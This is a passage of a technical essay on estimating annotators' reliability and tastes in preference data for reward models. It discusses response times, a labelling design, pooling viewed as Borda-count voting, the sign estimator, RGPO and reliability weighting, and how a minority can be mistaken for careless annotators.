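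Annotators could supply the labels instead, by marking each response as acceptable or not and as excellent or not. These labels would also help to identify each annotator's discrimination, αₐ. If annotator a perceives a response's value with normal noise of standard deviation 1/αₐ, then z₁ − z₂ = αₐ(τ₂ − τ₁), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the thresholds for "acceptable" and "excellent", and z₁ and z₂ are the probits of the shares of comparable responses that the annotator places above them. Suppose one annotator calls 93% of these responses acceptable and 69% excellent, while another gives 77% and 60%. If the distance between the thresholds is set to 1 for both, their discriminations are about 1 and 0.5. But the second annotator may judge just as sharply and see less distance between "acceptable" and "excellent". The analyst has to assume that everyone sees the same distance, much as using an anchor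 feature requires assuming that everyone values that feature equally.

### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a clear preference. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses this regularity to infer preferences from noisy choices without assuming a distribution for the noise, which is impossible from choice shares alone. Suppose an annotator reads the same pair many times. The longer response seems better by 0.5 on 60% of readings, and the shorter one seems better by 2 on the other 40%. The annotator usually chooses the longer response, although the shorter one is worth 0.5 more on average.

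Response times would expose the asymmetry, because the choices of the shorter response would be quick. If p is the share of choices that go to response i, and Fᵢ(t) is the share of those choices made within t seconds, the condition of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues for concluding that i has at least as high a value as j is

(1 − p)·Fⱼ(t) ≤ p·Fᵢ(t) for every t.

The annotator must have chosen i at least as often as j by every deadline. The example fails this condition at short deadlines, so an analyst would draw no conclusion from the 60% share.

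If the noise is symmetric, we can also use response times to infer preferences between items that nobody compared. Suppose an annotator chooses C over A 80% of the time and C over B 60% of the time. We measure the strength of each preference by the (1 − p)/p percentile of the response times for choosing C, where p is how often the annotator chooses C. This is the 25th percentile for the comparison with A and the 67th for the comparison with B. If these are 12 and 20 seconds, the shorter time means that C leads A by more than it leads B, so the annotator prefers B to A.

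This method needs a distribution of response times for each pair, whereas preference annotators usually see a pair once. Pooling many people's times would provide that distribution, and might show that the 40 people who preferred the short necklace response felt more strongly than the other 60. But the times would show the same pattern if those 40 people just read faster.

Applications to reward learning avoid the need for repetition by assuming a specific model of decisions. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates at an average rate equal to the reward gap r, plus random noise, until it reaches a barrier at a or −a. The probability of choosing the better response and the average time are

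P = σ(2ar) and E[T] = a·tanh(ar)/r.

Choices alone identify only the product ar. For example, a hasty annotator with a = 1 and r = 0.5 and a cautious one with a = 2 and r = 0.25 both choose the better response 73% of the time. Their average times are 0.92 and 3.70 units, so an analyst who also has response times can tell them apart. But r is still a ratio, so doubling the reward gap, the barrier and the noise in the evidence changes neither choices nor times. Response times can therefore separate caution from the rest of discrimination, but not strong tastes from clear perception.

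Sawarni and colleagues assume one reward function for everyone and, in their main analysis, a known barrier. Their training objective is designed to keep small errors in predicting the average response time from having much effect on the reward estimates. It outperformed training on choices alone in tests with synthetic data and images. Using their variance formulas, we find that response times add a lot on easy pairs but little on close pairs, where momentary error matters most. For a pair with a gap of 3, which people judge correctly 99.8% of the time, adding response times reduces the per-label variance of the estimated gap from 101 to 3. For a gap of 0.5, the variance falls only from 1.27 to 1.08.

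Reading time can also obscure hesitation. The two necklace responses total 409 words, which take about 1.7 minutes to read at 240 words per minute, so a few extra seconds of hesitation would be hard to detect. *ResponseRank* compares times only within each annotator and among responses of similar length, and uses only their order. In simulations, it matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, however, real response times did not help, possibly because annotators also had to grade each response on several criteria and justify their choices. Using agreement among the four annotators as the measure of preference strength improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, by 3.0 points. For data like MultiPref, having several annotators label each comparison therefore seems more useful than recording response times.

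Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times for annotators whose rewards differ. They want a transformer to infer a new person's reward from a few example choices. They prove that a simple one-layer version remains biased for some people, however many choices it sees, and conclude that binary labels are insufficient. That conclusion is too broad, because under the Bradley–Terry model they assume, logistic regression on the new person's choices would recover the person's reward weights, given enough varied pairs. The one-layer transformer fails because it applies one fixed linear rule to everyone's average choices.

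Sun and colleagues report that adding response times fixes the problem, in theory and in experiments on synthetic and human decisions. In the diffusion model, average choice (counted as 1 or −1) divided by average time equals r/a, which is linear in the reward weights, so a linear rule can work. It works across people only if they have the same barrier. If we assumed a barrier of 1 for the cautious annotator above, we would estimate a gap of 0.125, half the true value.

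### A design for 20,000 labels

Suppose a developer can pay for 20,000 comparisons. At two minutes each and $14 an hour, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators' pay comes to about $9,300. One reasonable design uses 100 annotators with 200 labels each:

1. In the first session, each annotator judges 80 ordinary pairs and 20 anchor pairs, in random order and with separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't judge".
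2. At least three days later, they judge 40 new ordinary pairs, 20 new anchor pairs, and 40 randomly chosen repeats of ordinary pairs from the first session. Half of the repeats have the responses in reversed order.
3. Five annotators, assigned at random, see each ordinary pair. The 12,000 first judgments therefore cover 2,400 pairs.
4. All 100 annotators see the same 40 anchor pairs. In each, the two responses are nearly identical, but one contains a planted flaw, such as an arithmetic mistake, a missing step or an ignored instruction.
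5. A random half of the annotators receive a factual briefing before they start.

If an annotator's true self-agreement is 75%, an estimate from 40 repeats has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/40), or 6.8 percentage points. Forty repeats are therefore enough to identify someone who answers at random (50%), but not to rank ordinary annotators.

For discrimination, let the anchor pairs have a gap of g. The standard error from n pairs is roughly

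1 / √( n·g²·φ(αg)² / [Φ(αg)(1 − Φ(αg))] ),

where φ is the normal density. With a gap of 1.5, an annotator with a discrimination of 1 chooses correctly 93% of the time, and 40 pairs give a standard error of 0.20. For a discrimination of 0.5 it is 0.15, so the design can just about distinguish these two people. Pairs that are too easy are nearly useless for this purpose. If the flawed response were gibberish, with a gap of 4, the standard error would be about 1.7, although a few such pairs would still catch an annotator who had mixed up the buttons.

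The same budget could also go to fewer people with more labels each, or the reverse. The table keeps the proportions of repeats and anchor pairs fixed. Its last row gives a lower limit that would apply even if we knew each annotator's taste exactly.

| | 50 annotators | 100 annotators | 200 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels per annotator | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Repeats per annotator | 80 | 40 | 20 |
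| Anchor pairs per annotator | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Standard error of one annotator's self-agreement | 4.8 points | 6.8 points | 9.7 points |
| Standard error of one annotator's discrimination | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Relative standard error of a taste variance, at least | 20% | 14% | 10% |

Developers should hire fewer people if they want to give careless individuals less weight, and more if they want to know how much tastes vary. Measuring the effect of the briefing requires little precision per person, because the comparison is between two groups. If annotators' weights on accuracy have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two groups of 50 has a standard error of about 0.06, so an effect of 0.5 would be easy to detect.

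Repeats and anchor pairs are most informative together. Someone who does badly on both is probably careless. Someone who contradicts themselves on ordinary pairs but does well on the anchors probably has weak preferences about those pairs, and more training would not help. An annotator who is consistent but fails the anchors may overlook a particular kind of flaw, may not mind it, or may have misunderstood the task. The quickest way to find out which is to show them a few of the flaws and ask whether they would still make the same choice.

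## Using the estimates in a reward model

A developer who has estimated annotators' discrimination and tastes still has to decide how to use the estimates in training. The table lists the main options, with the pooled model for comparison, and the value judgment behind each.

| Use of the labels | Value judgment |
|---|---|
| Pool all labels | Every label counts once, however strongly the annotator feels |
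| Weight labels by reliability | People who depart from the estimated true preference deserve less influence |
| Filter annotators | Some of those people deserve no influence |
| Fit separate rewards for groups or individuals | People should get what they choose, including any errors in their choices |
| Average tastes over a chosen population | Everyone in that population counts equally, and one person's gain can offset another's loss |

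### Pooling as a voting rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that a pooled model, which has no annotator terms, still combines annotators' preferences by a particular voting rule, the Borda count. The Borda count of a response is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. With unlimited labels and a freely fitted score for each response, a pooled model ranks responses exactly by Borda count.

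Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, no small change in the score rᵢ of response i can improve the training objective. This requires that

average over j of σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = average over j of P(i over j).

The right side is the Borda count of i. The left side rises with rᵢ, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

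Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Suppose information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, is worth −1 to 80% of users and +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is 1.2. But if users always choose what they prefer, it loses 80% of its comparisons with a reply on another subject, and the pooled model scores it lower than that reply.

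The ranking can also depend on which responses the developer sampled. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. When the third response rises from 2% to 4% of the samples, the pooled model switches its preference between the other two, although nobody's tastes have changed. If the developer takes majority votes before training, responses are instead ranked by how many head-to-head contests they win (the Copeland rule), according to Halpern and colleagues.

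Pooling ranks responses by their average value if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same spread for every response. Equal spread would require people to disagree as much about a plain factual answer as about a refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons. Annotator identifiers help by showing which labels came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of these labels to estimate how much people differ, and then partly correct direct preference optimization (DPO) for those differences.

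### How pooling discounts strong preferences

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the same distortion as a weighted average of people's tastes. Let d be the difference between two responses' features and θₐ the weights of annotator a, who chooses the first response with probability σ(θₐ·d). The pooled model replaces all the θₐ with a single list θ̂. Its best fit satisfies

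E[σ(θ̂·d) d] = E[σ(θₐ·d) d],

where the average on the right runs over annotators as well as pairs. Now suppose that d has a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix S. A result called Stein's lemma says that, for any smooth function g,

E[g(θ·d) d] = E[g′(θ·d)] Sθ.

Applying it to both sides and canceling S leaves

θ̂ ∝ E[w(θₐ) θₐ], with w(θₐ) = E[σ′(θₐ·d)].

Since σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), the weight w is largest for annotators whose choices are close to random and smallest for those whose choices are nearly deterministic. Suppose two annotators weigh features in the same proportions, but the latent differences between responses have a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 4 for the second. Their weights are 0.207 and 0.091. A plain average of θₐ would give the second annotator four times the influence of the first, but the pooled fit gives the second only 4 × 0.091/0.207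 ≈ 1.8 times as much.

Aouad and colleagues go further and say, mistakenly, that the pooled fit ignores the most certain annotators altogether. As the standard deviation s grows, w shrinks like 0.40/s, so an annotator's influence, the product sw, levels off at 0.40 instead of falling to zero. The most certain annotators have about twice the influence of someone with s = 1.

Whether the discount is unfair depends on the split between discrimination and taste, which the labels do not determine. Aouad and colleagues assume that every annotator has the same amount of noise, so a large θₐ means a strong preference, and the pooled fit gives it too little weight. But if the second annotator has the same tastes as the first and discriminates four times as sharply, an average of tastes would count the two equally, and the pooled fit gives the second too much influence.

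### The sign estimator

Their remedy, the sign estimator, relies on the majority preferring the response with the higher average value on every pair. This holds when tastes are normally distributed because, in the earlier calculation, taste differences shrank a gap of g to g/√(1 + τ²), which changes its size but never its sign. It also holds for any other distribution of tastes that is symmetric around its mean. The sign estimator chooses the reward that predicts the most labels correctly, regardless of the margin. Because the number of correct predictions changes in jumps, Aouad and colleagues train on a smooth approximation that they gradually sharpen. If tastes are symmetric and some technical conditions hold, the error in the estimated direction of the average taste shrinks like n^(−1/3) with n labels, so halving it takes about eight times as many labels.

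They tested the method on 200 simulated people. Each was a language model, GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a summary of a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They recorded its probability of choosing each response in 43,834 pairs, fitted weights on 2,880 features to each simulated person, and treated the average of these weights as the true direction. With 200,000 labels, the ordinary pooled estimate was 63° from the true direction and the sign estimate was 41° from it. The pooled estimate ranked about 12% of pairs wrongly, and the sign estimate about 8%. The sign estimate also beat a method that sorted people into two, three or five groups.

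Differences in taste may explain only part of this improvement. When Aouad and colleagues multiplied the variance of people's preferences by 12, the pooled error rose only from 63° to 74°. This suggests that much of the original error had another source, such as the difficulty of estimating 2,880 weights. A run in which all 200 people had identical tastes would show how much of the error comes from other sources.

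The sign estimator also fails on the example that Aouad and colleagues use to motivate it. Suppose 70% of people value a response at 1 and the other 30% at −3, relative to an alternative at zero. The average is −0.2, but about 53% of choices favor the response, so the pooled model ranks it first. The sign estimator does too, because it follows the majority. If the 30% value the response at −10 instead, the average falls to −2.3, but both methods still rank it first. The symmetry assumption excludes this case and the Pell Grant case because, in both, a minority feels much more strongly than the majority.

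### Choosing the population

The general equation offers another way to compute an average. If the random taste shifts average to zero among people with the same traits, the average value of response i in a population is

μᵢ + x̄·γᵢ,

where x̄ is the list of average traits in that population. The developer chooses x̄, which could describe the annotators, the product's users or the adults of a country.

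If experts and novices have equal discrimination, the earlier response with one fewer error but 140 more words is worth 0.30 more than its rival to experts and 0.20 less to novices. It therefore leads in a dataset that is half expert, like MultiPref, but trails by 0.10 if 80% of the product's users are novices. If novices have half the experts' discrimination, it trails in both populations. The choice of population therefore changes which response leads in the first case but not the second, and the labels can't determine which case holds.

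A developer might prefer to protect whoever is worst off instead of maximizing an average. Comparisons alone don't show who that is, because they don't reveal the absolute level of anyone's values. Shirali and colleagues proved that only weighted averages avoid this problem, and they favor equal weights. But even an average needs a common unit, and one way to choose it is to treat everyone's noise as equal.

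Giving each user a separate reward makes comparisons between people unnecessary. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a hidden variable for each user and let the reward depend on it. A user's discrimination does not affect how such a reward ranks responses, but their bias does, so a user who mistakes confident prose for accuracy will get more confident prose. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalization may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

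### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Most methods that use annotator estimates weight or relabel the data and then train a single model. Huang and colleagues call theirs Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). It assumes that each pair has one true label: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. For each annotator, a table records how often they give each label when each of the three is true. The method then works as follows:

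1. Use the current tables to calculate how probable each true label is for every pair.
2. Use these probabilities to update each annotator's table.
3. Repeat until the estimates settle.
4. Score each annotator's reliability as their average probability of giving the true label.
5. Give each pair its most probable label, and drop the ties.
6. Train on the remaining pairs, with more weight on those where reliable annotators agree.

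The weights in the last step have a mild effect, since a pair on which reliable annotators split evenly would get a weight of 0.50 and a unanimous pair 0.88. Dropping ties has a larger effect, because the share of pairs that count as ties rises from 12% under simple aggregation on both datasets to 29% on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2.

Huang and colleagues added RGPO to DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. The table shows win rates against older GPT-4 models on two automated benchmarks, without and with RGPO. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for response length.

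| Data and method | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
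| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO improves 22 of the 24 results, usually by one to three points. The largest gain, from 6.1 to 26.1 on Arena-Hard, makes up only part of the drop caused by training without RGPO, since Llama scored 36.9 before any of this training.

It is less clear that the gains come from knowing which annotators are reliable. For HelpSteer2, Huang and colleagues had no annotator identifiers, so they used each label's position in the list of annotations instead. They found systematic differences between positions, but a position need not correspond to one person. On MultiPref, most annotators with reliability below 0.4 had simply labeled very few pairs. Dropping disputed pairs could alone produce much of the improvement, which could be tested by dropping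 the same number of pairs based only on vote share. The benchmarks report one overall win rate, so they can't show whether the method serves people with minority tastes worse.

### A minority mistaken for careless annotators

Suppose 100 annotators label equal numbers of two kinds of response pair. In accuracy pairs, one response contains an error, and everyone prefers the other. In style pairs, one response is cautious and the other is direct, and 80 annotators prefer the cautious one while 20 prefer the direct one. Each annotator chooses the response they prefer 90% of the time, and there are no ties.

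If RGPO takes the majority's preference as the true label, the 80 annotators get a reliability of 0.9. The other 20 match the true label in 90% of accuracy pairs and 10% of style pairs, so they get 0.5, the score of someone who guesses. Their labels then carry no information in the model, even on accuracy pairs, where they are as good as anyone else's. Suppose two of the 80 and three of the 20 label a style pair, and each votes for their preferred style. The direct response wins 3 to 2, but the method puts the probability that the cautious one is truly better at 81/82, or 99%. (Had the 20 labeled only style pairs, their score would be 0.1, and the method would count their votes in reverse, as with negative discrimination.)

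Ignoring the 20 can change which response gets the higher reward. Suppose caution is worth 1 to the 80 and −1 to the 20, an average of 0.6, while a direct response has greater accuracy worth 0.8 to everyone. A reward that counts everyone's tastes equally should score the direct response 0.2 higher, but one that ignores the 20 scores the cautious response 0.2 higher, because the average value of caution rises to 1.

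The opposite mistake is to treat careless labels as a point of view. Suppose the 20 choose direct responses only because those are quicker to read, and would value caution as much as the others do if they paid attention. The labels could be the same, but caution would be worth 1 to everyone, and the cautious response should win.

| What is true of the 20 | Developer counts their choices as tastes | Developer ignores their choices |
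|---|---|---|
| They value directness | Chooses the direct response, which is right | Chooses the cautious response, which costs the 20 annotators 1.8 each and benefits the 80 by 0.2 each |
| They are careless | Chooses the direct response, which costs all 100 annotators 0.2 each | Chooses the cautious response, which is right |

Either mistake causes an average loss of 0.2 per person. A developer who cares only about the average should therefore ignore the 20 whenever carelessness is the more likely explanation. But if the 20 are a real minority, ignoring them concentrates the loss on a few people, which is a reason to require stronger evidence of carelessness first. Using separate rewards as a compromise would also be risky. If the 20 are careless, a reward fitted to their choices would give them direct responses even when both responses are equally accurate, a loss of 1 each time.

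### Cases for and against weighting

Weighting works best when errors are random. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a weight from 0 to 1, where 1 accepts the label, 0.5 ignores it and 0 reverses it. They trained a small language model on 19,852 comparisons after flipping some of the labels at random. With 30% flipped, ordinary DPO won 34.5% of comparisons against a model trained on the original labels, and the weighted version won 55.1%. The weighted version also won 52.8% with no labels flipped, so part of its advantage does not come from correcting the flips. Still, random errors that reflected nobody's values made ordinary DPO much worse, and weighting avoided that loss.

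In the same experiments, the method flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels at each flip rate, and at most half of the labels it flagged had been flipped. Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well anyone could detect flipped labels with one label per pair. If 60% of honest labels would favor one response, even someone who knew this would have at least a 40% chance of error in telling a flipped label from an honest one, assuming both are equally likely beforehand.

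Weighting does much worse when the unusual labels follow a pattern. In simulations where label flips depended on a feature of the responses, the direction estimated by ordinary DPO was off by about 34° on average, and the weighted estimate by 32°. With the correct labels, the error would have been 9°. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on most comparisons being reliable and that a minority of flips tied to a feature can ruin its starting point. A minority of annotators with different values would produce such a pattern, and the labels treated as correct would then be wrong for those people.

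Some developers apply reliability scores to questions of value anyway. *RA-DPO* (2026) trains models to detect sexism, a task on which Kraus and Kroll expect reasonable people to differ. It takes the majority's label as the preferred answer and counts agreement with the majority as part of an example's reliability. One version trains only on the highest-scoring examples, which removes many of the cases where people disagree about what is sexist.

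Filtering out whole annotators carries the same risk, as the tolerant raters in PluriHarms showed. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) compared common methods for removing spammers from subjective tasks and found that some were far more likely than others to remove honest annotators who disagreed. Spammers often answered less randomly than other people, for instance by repeating the same answer. A filter that removes annotators with erratic or unusual labels can therefore miss spammers and remove honest dissenters.

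A developer can reduce this risk by estimating reliability only on anchor pairs, such as the accuracy pairs in the example above. If the 20 annotators really valued directness, all 100 would get a reliability of 0.9, and the 20 would keep their full weight in votes on style. If the 20 were careless, they would probably miss some errors and score lower. This method would not catch an annotator who finds every error but is still swayed by a confident tone when both responses are accurate.
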